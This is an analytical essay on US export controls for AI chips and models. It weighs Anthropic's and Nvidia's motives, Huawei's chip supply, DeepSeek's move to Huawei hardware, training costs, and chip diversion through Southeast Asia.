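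Anthropic also proposed a way to score the severity of a jailbreak, which is a method of getting round a model's safeguards. One of the four criteria is how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, and the one Amazon found would score low on it. The criterion is sensible, but Anthropic proposed a standard that would have cleared its own product. It invited Amazon, Microsoft and Google to help draft the final version, and Amazon at least had shown that it would report a problem with Fable.

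The order treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that BIS had taken the opposite position on cloud software since 2009. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Anthropic, which was already suing the Pentagon over a different decision, did not make that argument in its public statements.

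Anthropic may simply have thought negotiating would be faster, and 18 days suggests that it was. But it also wanted Washington to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad, and a court ruling that remote use is never an export could have made that harder. Keeping quiet on the legal question therefore served that goal, whether Anthropic pursued it from conviction or for profit.

### "Rules for thee, but not for me"

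The lobbyist Jon Decker accused Anthropic of hypocrisy in the Washington Examiner that July. He wrote that Anthropic had spent months lobbying for controls on Nvidia's chips and then protested, in "rules for thee, but not for me" fashion, when the government controlled the company's own models. He also incorrectly said the government had put export controls on GPT-5.6.

Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

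The usual reply is that selling chips to China and letting allies use a model are different questions. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, instead accused the administration of inconsistency for wanting to export advanced chips to China while banning Britain from using the best American models. Anthropic's position is at least coherent, since it wants to keep both chips and models from China and supply both to friendly countries. It already barred use of Claude from within China, so most of the foreigners whom the order cut off were people it did not want to exclude.

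That answers Decker's version of the charge, but a better version is about standards of proof. Anthropic asks the government to deny chips to every Chinese buyer without showing that a particular buyer would misuse them, yet it demanded detailed evidence of harm when the government restricted Fable. A Chinese cloud company with ordinary commercial customers could make the same complaint about chip controls.

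A practical reason to treat the two differently is that a chip in a Chinese data centre is beyond American control, so the decision has to come before the sale, whereas Anthropic can correct a mistake with Fable after release, as it did in June. It runs Fable on computers it can switch off and keeps customers' data for 30 days to help it detect misuse. The same reasoning would support more leniency towards Chinese companies that rent chips in American-run data centres, because the operators can cut them off, but Anthropic wants strict limits there.

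Nothing suggests that the order changed Anthropic's position on chips. The company's statements of 12 and 30 June do not mention chips. But the order made controls on models expensive for Anthropic without much changing how chip controls affect its business, so the company would probably keep supporting chip controls whether it was motivated by conviction or self-interest.

### Chip denial before DeepSeek's R1

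Amodei wanted to deny China chips before Chinese labs were much of a threat to Anthropic's sales. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, he proposed that a coalition of democracies block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. Chinese open-weight models still had under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024. DeepSeek released R1, the model that caused Nvidia's shares to fall, in January 2025.

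Amodei made the security argument before cheap competitors to Claude appeared, as someone who believed it would. If he had taken it up to protect Claude from them, he would probably have done so when they appeared. The timing is decent evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that DeepSeek's success frightened Anthropic into supporting controls.

The best rival explanation is that a company was acting on a financial interest it expected to have later. Chinese companies were already releasing capable open models in 2024, and an executive who expected AI to become enormously valuable could have foreseen that these companies would compete for the money.

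Anthropic's demands also grew as the competition did. But over the same period, AI became far more capable and the loopholes in the controls became better known, so a sincere supporter would have asked for more too. The growth in demands is therefore weak evidence about whether self-interest or security explains Anthropic's position.

### Giving up Chinese-owned customers

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to any company more than half owned by Chinese companies, wherever it is based. Until then, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could pay for Claude like any other customer. Amodei later said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $5 billion a year, so a loss of $300 million, for example, would have been 6% of it. Outsiders can't easily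 check the company's estimate of the loss.

American law did not forbid these sales, so a company acting only out of narrow self-interest would have kept the customers. Anthropic dropped them, as a company that believed its own warnings about China would. Dropping them is better evidence of conviction than Anthropic's campaign for chip controls, because the cost fell on the company itself rather than on Nvidia or DeepSeek.

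It is not conclusive, because Anthropic had at least three business reasons to do the same thing:

- Chinese labs could use a subsidiary's account to copy Claude's abilities, and a cheaper imitation might cost Anthropic more than the subsidiary paid.
- Anthropic was selling to American defence and intelligence agencies, which prefer suppliers without Chinese customers.
- AI labs were short of computing power, so Anthropic could sell some of the freed capacity to someone else.

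The copying explanation is the most convincing of these, given Anthropic's later complaint about distillation. But closing legitimate accounts was a poor defence against labs willing to use false ones. Later events weakened the explanation that Anthropic wanted to please government customers. In early 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon named it a supply-chain risk. A company whose main aim was to keep those customers would probably have agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

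### Criticising a new investor

In November 2025, Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In the same deal, Microsoft promised up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft's cloud, which would run on Nvidia chips. The deal made Anthropic more dependent on Nvidia for both money and chips.

Self-interest seems to predict that Anthropic would then say less about chip sales to China, or at least say it more politely, while conviction predicts no change. In January 2026 Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, which was harsher than anything in his essay on DeepSeek a year before. Anthropic was still campaigning for tighter controls in May and June.

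But Anthropic may have risked very little with this criticism. The full $10 billion would equal only about 1% of the company's $965 billion valuation in May 2026. Nvidia also had reasons to stay, because it would earn money from Anthropic's computing contract and any rise in the value of its stake. And Anthropic had other suppliers if relations broke down.

Anthropic may also have been protecting its reputation. It presents itself to customers and recruits as the lab that takes danger seriously, and going quiet after taking Nvidia's money would have damaged that image. A reputation for independence is worth some sacrifice, particularly a small one. But Amodei could have protected it by repeating his old arguments in a milder tone, so his insulting comparison seems more likely to have come from conviction or temper than from calculation.

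### Nvidia as its Chinese sales shrank

For Nvidia the change went the other way, as a very important market almost disappeared. In *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, Dyos (2025) reports that Huang called export control "a failure" in May 2025, after the government stopped sales of the H20. Days later, according to Fortune (2025), Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory, less than the $5.5 billion it had first estimated.

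A year later, in a CNBC interview carried by Ubirata Online, he said Nvidia had "largely conceded" China's AI chip market to Huawei, though he called demand there "quite large". Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of chips to China in its latest quarter, all older Hopper models, according to Tao and Chi (2026) in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. That was about 2% of its revenue. Nvidia's $130 billion revenue forecast for the following quarter assumed no such sales to China, according to Wraight (2026) in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*.

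Nvidia's other business grew so quickly that even a full return to China would matter less than it once did. The table compares Huang's May 2025 estimate of the Chinese market, $50 billion a year, with Nvidia's total revenue, calculated by multiplying each quarter's figure by four. The latest figure comes from Nvidia.

| Results reported | Quarterly revenue ($ billion) | Yearly rate ($ billion) | $50 billion as a share |
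|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 44.1 | 176 | 28% |
| May 2026 | 81.6 | 326 | 15% |
| November 2026 | 115.8 | 463 | 11% |

In September 2026 Nvidia was still lobbying against the chip provisions in the defence bill, although its sales in China at the time gave it little reason to. A belief that American chips in China make the US safer would explain this persistence, but the hope of earning the $50 billion in future sales would explain it equally well.

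The details of Huang's requests fit commercial interest fairly closely. In May 2025 he was defending sales of the H20, a deliberately weakened chip. That December he said he supported export controls but that limiting the performance of chips for Chinese buyers would only drive those buyers away, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*. Within days Trump approved the much stronger H200. By March 2026 Nvidia had resumed making H200s for China, though it had not yet delivered any, and Huang was citing Trump's wish not to concede markets "unnecessarily", according to Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China*.

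Huang thus asked for more when he had a chance of selling more. The market-share argument can justify this, since Huawei's chips were also improving. Nvidia's position would be more revealing if it opposed a sale it could profitably make. Huang's promise that American customers will get the newest chips first comes closest to this, but it costs Nvidia little while those customers buy everything it can produce.

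### After the board took over export compliance

On 17 November 2026, during Huang's brief absence from the company, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security and export compliance. The teams handling those subjects would report to the committee as well as to the interim chief executive, Colette Kress. Harvey Jones, the chairman, said Nvidia wanted to help build a framework to "safeguard national security while supporting continued technological innovation", but did not say whether the company should sell more to China.

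The Megaspeed investigation was under way, and Congress was considering tighter controls. At such a moment, a board protecting the company's interests would stress compliance and avoid the subject of China. A board convinced by the market-share argument might have restated it, but it could also have waited for a better time. CBS News' *Nvidia's board forms export oversight panel after scrutiny over China chip sales* connects the committee with growing concern that restricted chips had reached China, and political pressure seems the most likely reason for creating it. The committee's job is to see that Nvidia follows the rules, so creating it did not commit the company to any view of what the rules should be.

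Almost as soon as he was back in his job, Huang again defended competing in China, in his written statement to the House on 1 December. He had good reason to avoid the subject, so the statement is some evidence that he believes the argument. He said less about it before the Senate two days later. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) describes senators at that hearing questioning his judgment and credibility and calling for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors.

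Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the Global Times that the committee might lead Nvidia to restrict itself and lose its competitive edge. If Nvidia turned down a profitable sale that BIS had licensed, it would be giving up money for security, as Anthropic did when it dropped its Chinese-owned customers. Nvidia's decision to drop Megaspeed is a weaker example, because Commerce investigators were already asking questions.

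## Would selling chips keep China dependent on American technology?

If Huang's market-share argument is right, letting Nvidia sell to China will lead Chinese companies to buy its chips and keep writing software for CUDA, and Huawei will grow more slowly. This can be checked without knowing Huang's motives, and Washington's decisions to allow sales of the H20 and then the H200 now provide some evidence.

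### Is Huawei short of customers or of chips?

Nvidia's sales take business from Huawei only if Huawei has chips it would otherwise sell. In 2026 Huawei has had more orders than chips. It recently raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60%, citing tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The company said in September that it could not keep up with demand, as Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, according to *China’s AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026).

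Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. For 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations cites a US government figure of 200,000 AI chips for all of China, and reports from people familiar with Huawei's plans that put the company's output at 300,000 to 400,000. The research group Epoch AI puts Huawei's total at 800,000. Some of the difference may come from foreign parts. Huawei used a shell company to get around US sanctions and buy the processors for many of its Ascend AI chips from TSMC, so its total output is a poor measure of what Chinese factories can make.

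Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips for 2026, based mainly on how much memory Huawei can get. The most capable AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. American controls have cut China off from the main foreign suppliers of HBM since December 2024.

| Source of memory | Huawei chip | Estimated number, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 |
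| Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

The total matches the number Huawei reportedly expects to ship, but the two figures are not fully independent because the largest entry in the total comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI inferred its smuggling estimate from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls it highly speculative.

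Huawei's 1.5 million chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Nvidia's output for the year equals about 23 million H100s, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power. Feith gave the Senate a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, 1% to 2% of American production.

Huawei will probably use up the stockpiled foreign memory in 2026. If it then has only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to produce chips equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2028, hardly more than this year. Chips with slower memory, like the 950PR, would add to that total.

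Huawei's other possible limit is SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes its processors. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in 2025 that SMIC would have enough capacity by the end of that year, putting its advanced production at 45,000 silicon wafers a month and Huawei's needs at 20,000 at most. But Kok and her colleagues quote a bank analyst who says SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, though that figure may include its older production lines. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend chips, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. Huawei's problem in 2026 is making enough chips, whether memory or SMIC is the tighter limit.

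This weakens the simplest version of Huang's argument, because selling an H200 to China this year doesn't reduce the number of chips Huawei sells. But Nvidia's absence still lets Huawei charge more. Suppose Huawei sells 100,000 chips at $20,000 each, for $2 billion. If it raises the price by 60%, it earns $3.2 billion from the same number of chips and can spend the extra $1.2 billion on research and software. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

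That is probably the best remaining argument that selling would hold Huawei back, but the controls on chipmaking machines weaken it by limiting how quickly Huawei can turn extra profit into more chips.

The shortage may not last, either. Epoch AI calculates that in an optimistic scenario, Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. That would still be far less than Nvidia makes, but the market-share argument depends on whether Huawei can supply China. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to meet about 86% of domestic demand by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. If they can, an Nvidia sale would often replace a Chinese one by then, as Huang says it does now.

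### How Huawei's chips compare

The 950DT performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and has similar memory bandwidth. Nvidia's B300, a current Blackwell chip, performs almost seven times as many 4-bit operations per second as the 950DT, according to Epoch AI.

Huawei's disadvantage is smaller per dollar than per chip. If Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much processing per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Memory bandwidth often limits inference, so a buyer who mainly wants to run models gives up less by choosing Huawei than one who wants to train them.

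Tom's Hardware rates Huawei more highly. It places the cheaper 950PR between the H100 and H200 and cites an estimate that the chip is 2.8 times as fast as the H20. That estimate relies on a 4-bit format the H20 doesn't support. Epoch AI's comparison with the H100 is fairer because it uses a format both chips support.

Even a fair comparison of specifications may overstate how well Huawei's chips perform. The older 910C has specifications close to the H100's, but DeepSeek's researchers found it delivered about 60% of the H100's performance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Huawei tries to compensate by linking thousands of chips into one system. Epoch AI thinks this is where Huawei competes best, but the company hasn't published the measurements needed to check how well its largest systems work.

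### Self-reliance before and after the controls

Beijing wanted its own chips long before the export controls of October 2022. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and a year later it published Made in China 2025, a plan to replace foreign technology in important industries, including semiconductors. Huawei launched the Ascend line in 2018, according to a timeline from Caixin Global (2025). American sanctions barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020, two years before the controls.

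Feith points out that China now leads in solar panels, batteries, electric cars and high-speed rail, although the US never imposed comparable controls on them. He concludes that looser chip controls would not stop China from developing its own chips but would instead subsidise the effort. His argument is persuasive about what the Chinese government wants.

If Huang is right that Nvidia once had 95% of the market, Chinese companies were still buying almost all their AI chips from Nvidia years after Beijing began paying for alternatives. They wanted the best chips, whatever the government preferred. The controls took those chips away, which gave the companies a commercial reason to go along with Beijing's plan.

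Huawei's efforts have sped up since then. In August 2025 it opened the code of CANN, its counterpart to CUDA, to outside developers, and a month later it announced four new generations of Ascend chips. In September 2026 it brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. Kok and her colleagues report that analysts expect the November 2026 limits on renting chips abroad to turn domestic chips from a backup into a priority.

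But the timing doesn't prove that the controls caused all of this. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls, and demand for AI chips then rose worldwide. Chinese chipmakers would have grown quickly even without the controls.

### What Beijing did when Washington allowed sales

By late August 2025, some Chinese customers had American licences for the H20, but Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had not shipped any chips under them (Fortune, 2025). The delay was partly because Nvidia and the US government had not finished their agreement on the 15% payment. In mid-September, Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips. Huawei announced its long-term chip plans the next day, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025).

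The Council on Foreign Relations thought China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get stronger chips. Washington later cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the stronger H200, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If Beijing had refused the H20 only to get a chip like this, it should have let the companies buy it freely.

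It didn't. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), also from Reuters, describes what happened:

- In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for inference.
- Several large internet companies then received about 10,000 each.
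- By early November about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

These figures come from unnamed sources. Beijing may still have been bargaining, this time for Blackwell chips, as Feith suggested in June. But it has turned away chips for months at a time even though Chinese companies badly want them, so it probably also means to protect China's own chipmakers.

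The two governments' rules also conflicted. According to Tom's Hardware, American rules required Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing had told them to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales last quarter, which as a rough estimate is 65,000 to 96,000 chips. The lower figure uses the price on China's unofficial market in late 2025, when an eight-chip H200 server cost roughly 2 million yuan, or about $37,000 per chip. Nvidia's own price was probably lower, and the higher figure assumes $25,000 per chip. Both figures are consistent with the report of 10,000 chips for each of several companies.

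Most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong can't be part of that revenue, because $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 is only $4,000 per chip. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the stockpile estimate is too high.

Beijing's policy lets Chinese labs use American chips for training, where Huawei is weakest, and reserves much of the inference market for Huawei. This is close to the worst result for Washington, because the sales strengthen Chinese AI without taking many customers from Huawei. Nvidia's supporters can answer that CUDA matters most for training, so even limited sales keep China's best researchers using it.

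Supporters of chip sales can also blame Washington for some of Beijing's caution. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, complained about US export controls in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), saying that the US "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". After the reversals over the H20, any buyer would want a second supplier. Still, allowing more sales now would not quickly restore trust, and Beijing could still decide how many chips to admit.

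Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow. At list price, the orders exceed $35 billion, nearly three times what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips this year. But the orders may not all become sales, and Beijing could block these cards too.

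### What Nvidia's market share shows

People on both sides of the debate cite Nvidia's falling share of the Chinese market. The figures come from different people and don't measure quite the same thing.

| Period | Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the restrictions | 95% | Huang |
| 2024 | 66% | Bernstein, an investment research firm |
| 2025 | 55% | Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm |
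| October 2025 | 0% | Huang |
| Coming years (forecast) | 8% | Bernstein |

The 55% and the zero can both be right, because the 55% covers all of 2025, including the months before the US stopped H20 sales in April. Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that he relied on Huawei's own data, and that the company admits reliable figures for Nvidia's share are hard to get.

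Washington probably caused most of the decline in Nvidia's Chinese market share up to the summer of 2025, first by limiting the company to weaker chips and then by stopping the H20. Beijing contributed increasingly from September 2025, and in 2026 it held up most of the H200s Washington had approved. Huang therefore can't blame the whole loss on American controls. His opponents also can't treat the low share as proof that Chinese companies would have left Nvidia anyway, because neither government has let those companies choose freely.

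The figures also overstate China's independence. Hutong Research estimates that data centres abroad supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, and much of that runs on American chips. A Chinese developer who rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia still uses CUDA, even though Nvidia has sold nothing in China.

### DeepSeek's move to Huawei

DeepSeek's recent history is the best test of whether CUDA locks Chinese developers in. When the company tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. In that case, CUDA did lock in a leading lab, even though the lab had expert help and a strong reason to switch.

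In April 2026, DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, which it had tuned for Huawei's chips and CANN. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to prepare its systems. Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud services offered V4 within hours of its release. That same month, Huang told Dwarkesh Patel how bad it would be for the US if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first, and V4 came very close to being such a release.

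The consequences so far are more modest than he feared. DeepSeek published V4's weights in standard formats that also work with CUDA-based software, so a foreign company can run the model on Nvidia chips. V4 also shows a move to Chinese chips more in inference than in training. The Straits Times reported in September that DeepSeek and similar labs still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips but used more Chinese chips to run them.

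DeepSeek also plans to run its models on at least 160,000 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 950DT output for 2026, which helps explain the long waits.

Huawei is making it easier to leave CUDA. Its earlier chips needed a style of programming incompatible with software written for Nvidia's. The 950 supports the style that CUDA uses, and Huawei gave up scarce space on the chip to add it. Epoch AI also describes how the shortage of Nvidia chips could improve CANN, Huawei's software. Labs that have to use Ascend chips find faults in CANN, Huawei fixes them, and the next lab has an easier time. This process has only begun, and CANN remains years behind, but the process supports Huang's warning that denying Chinese developers American chips gives them a reason to build up a rival.

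Developer counts show that Huawei's CANN software is still at an early stage. Tom's Hardware says CANN is thought to have more than four million developers, but Huawei's chairman put the number active each month at 5,270, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The larger number may include everyone who ever registered. The monthly count is more useful because people who don't use the software can't improve it.

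Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, told Global Times that Chinese chips can already handle many inference tasks, but that training the next generation of models is harder because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months. Global Times is a state newspaper with an incentive to play down China's dependence, so its report that training remains difficult is fairly credible. Chen also thinks Nvidia will lose CUDA's advantage once customers can run their models reliably on other chips.

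### Huawei's sales abroad

There is little sign that Huawei exports AI chips in any quantity. The Straits Times reports that the company is exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt and leads a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad, but the newspaper gives no shipment figures. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations found no evidence of any data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips that a Chinese company both owned and operated.

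Huawei has few chips to spare for export. The Council calculated that 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips planned for the United Arab Emirates had as much processing power as half the AI chips Huawei would make in China in 2025. Chinese customers wait a year for delivery, and each chip Huawei sends to Egypt lengthens the wait for one of them.

Beijing might accept that tradeoff for political reasons. A few thousand chips could meet many of a small government's needs and give Huawei a foothold before it has the capacity for large exports. Selling H200s to Chinese companies such as Alibaba would do little to stop Huawei from sending small shipments to countries such as Egypt.

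### What would change the answer

Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, and Beijing will decide how many American chips enter China. Both facts weaken the case for selling, which depends more on software and on the years around 2030 than on Huawei's present sales. But withholding chips also has drawbacks, because scarcity raises Huawei's prices and gives Chinese labs a reason to improve CANN, Huawei's software for its AI chips. Those labs will keep what they learn even if Washington later lifts the controls.

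Several developments in the next year or two could favour one side over the other.

| What to watch | Would favour selling | Would favour denial |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing admits the H200s held in Hong Kong | Huawei cuts prices or loses orders | Huawei's prices and waiting times barely change |
| Chinese labs can buy Nvidia chips freely | They drop their work on CANN | They keep moving to Huawei |
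| Foreign memory runs out | Huawei's output keeps rising quickly | Its output stalls |
| Huawei offers chips abroad | Foreign buyers choose them in order to run Chinese models | Buyers run the same models on American chips |

The second row would be the most informative, because the market-share argument assumes that developers who can get American chips will stay with them. Training matters most. If a Chinese lab trained a leading model entirely on Ascend chips while Nvidia was shut out, Huang could say the controls had pushed it to switch, but if it did the same when plenty of H200s were available, selling chips would not have kept it dependent.

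## Do the controls slow Chinese AI developers?

If Chinese labs would have progressed no faster with all the American chips they wanted, the compute-denial argument fails. The claim that Anthropic profits from the controls would also fail, because the controls would not have made Chinese labs easier to compete with.

### What DeepSeek V3 cost to train

Both sides cite V3, the model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the amount of computing used to train the model in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU, the kind of AI chip that Nvidia makes, working for one hour. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until October 2023.

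| Stage of training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training, on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training on instructions and reasoning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek had 2,048 of these chips working together, so the main training took about 1,300 hours, or 54 days.

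The $2 is an assumed rental price, and the total leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research and its smaller tests of methods and data. The table also omits the price of the chips and the training of the R1 reasoning model that V3 learned from. Reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 chips worth $1 billion imply about $20,000 each, which would make these 2,048 chips worth about $41 million.

The GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to the model's size and training data and predicted about 2.5 million, close to the reported figure.

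People who think the controls failed compare V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's model took 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as V3, on better chips, and performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). DeepSeek also got around the H800's one deliberate weakness, its slower links between chips. Its engineers wrote software that moves data between chips while they are still calculating, which hides nearly all of the delay.

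People who think the controls work quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". They can add that DeepSeek's V3 model needed American chips that the company could no longer legally buy by the time it released the model. V3 is therefore better evidence about the loose controls of 2022 and 2023 than about the tighter ones that followed.

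Much of V3's efficiency comes from a design that uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make it up) for each token. DeepSeek published the design, so American labs with more chips could use it too. V3 showed that a Chinese lab could build a very good model with few chips, but not how good a model DeepSeek would have built with 30 million GPU-hours.

### Where Chinese companies run short

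Zhipu, the Beijing lab behind the GLM models, released GLM 4.7 in December 2025. According to the Asia Society, demand overwhelmed Zhipu's servers, and the company capped daily sign-ups for its coding service at 20% of the earlier number. The Asia Society also sees signs of strain in DeepSeek's frequent service problems.

The Asia Society treats such shortages as direct evidence that the controls work. But any company has to ration a service when it lacks the chips to meet demand, whether or not export controls caused the shortage. Nvidia's H100 and H200 sold out in 2025, so American buyers were short of chips too.

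The November 2026 rule on rented computing power provides better evidence, because two large Chinese companies described the effects of that specific rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that training the next version of its Hunyuan model would now take longer and that the rule "sets everyone back in China" (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Tencent executives said the company had less usable compute, both rented and its own (Eastmoney, 2026, *腾讯高管谈最新收紧限制对AI影响*).

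Tencent expects little damage to its cloud business, which mostly runs existing models. Its strategy chief, James Mitchell, said a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips could do that work.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the rule would affect the next year's products and services. He suggested growth in cloud revenue could slow to between 30% and 45%, from 53% in the latest quarter, before recovering by 2028. He thought it was too early to judge the effect on Alibaba's Qwen models. He said chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, could already train very large models, but he didn't expect production to increase substantially until 2027 or 2028.

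Executives usually try to reassure investors, so it is fairly credible when they admit a delay. They could be blaming a foreign rule for a model that was running late anyway, but Lau and Mitchell carefully separated what the rule would harm from what it wouldn't, which makes an excuse less likely. Tencent's capital spending in the quarter was $12.2 billion, more than six times the figure a year earlier, so money was not the obstacle.

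Zhipu ran short of chips for serving customers, while Tencent worries about chips for training. Size probably explains the difference. An analyst at the bank Maybank told Kok and colleagues that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had invested early in their own data centres. He thought start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax were the most vulnerable, because they would have to rent from those rivals.

### How much compute China has

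In his paper for CSIS, Barath Harithas divided China's estimated 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 into three groups:

- 790,000 A800s and H800s, which Nvidia sold before the October 2023 rules;
- 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, from 2024 and 2025;
- 1.9 million Huawei chips, from the same two years.

By these figures, Nvidia's legal sales made up nearly 60% of China's total. But the figures were projections, and the two largest may be too high. The US stopped H20 sales for part of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's output that year at only 800,000. Harithas also left out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

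American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that US companies accounted for 96% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, with Nvidia at 67%, Google at 18% and Amazon at 11%. This counts chips by the company that designed them, so an Nvidia chip in Shanghai is part of the American share. The figure is a good measure of how much the world depends on American chips, but it doesn't measure how much compute Chinese labs can use.

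Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress projected that Chinese companies would be able to use the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in foreign data centres at the end of 2026. Hutong Research estimates that about 30% of their AI compute is abroad. If both are right, Chinese companies have the equivalent of roughly 3.3 million H100s in total. Nvidia alone is making about seven times that much computing power this year, though not all of it for American buyers.

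### Chips that reach China anyway

*No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), reports that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China. That is about 750,000 chips if each uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

Their public evidence comes from customs records. Taiwan, where most AI servers' chips are made, records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's records and as an import from Taiwan in China's. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China.

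That difference shows that a great many servers reach China through other countries, but it doesn't show that anyone smuggled them, because the customs category includes ordinary servers, which China may buy freely. SemiAnalysis infers from the price that many of them are AI servers. The Malaysian and Indonesian figures work out to $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, more than the average for servers shipped to the US, and the price rose sharply in 2026.

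The high prices could have other causes. Memory prices quadrupled in a year, which made ordinary servers more expensive, and customs officers might sometimes record a whole rack of servers as one unit. China also imports some AI chips legally, but the US requires H200s to pass through an American laboratory first, so there is little reason to ship them through Malaysia. These factors could account for part of the trade, but they seem unlikely to explain an average price of around $400,000, so diversion is probably a large part of the trade.

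However, the trade data support a much smaller figure than 1.5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026, which would buy 220,000 chips at $400,000 for an eight-chip server. Those chips would use about 0.44 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate must come from earlier years, other routes and the private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The company believes re-exports from the US are the largest source but gives no public figure for them.

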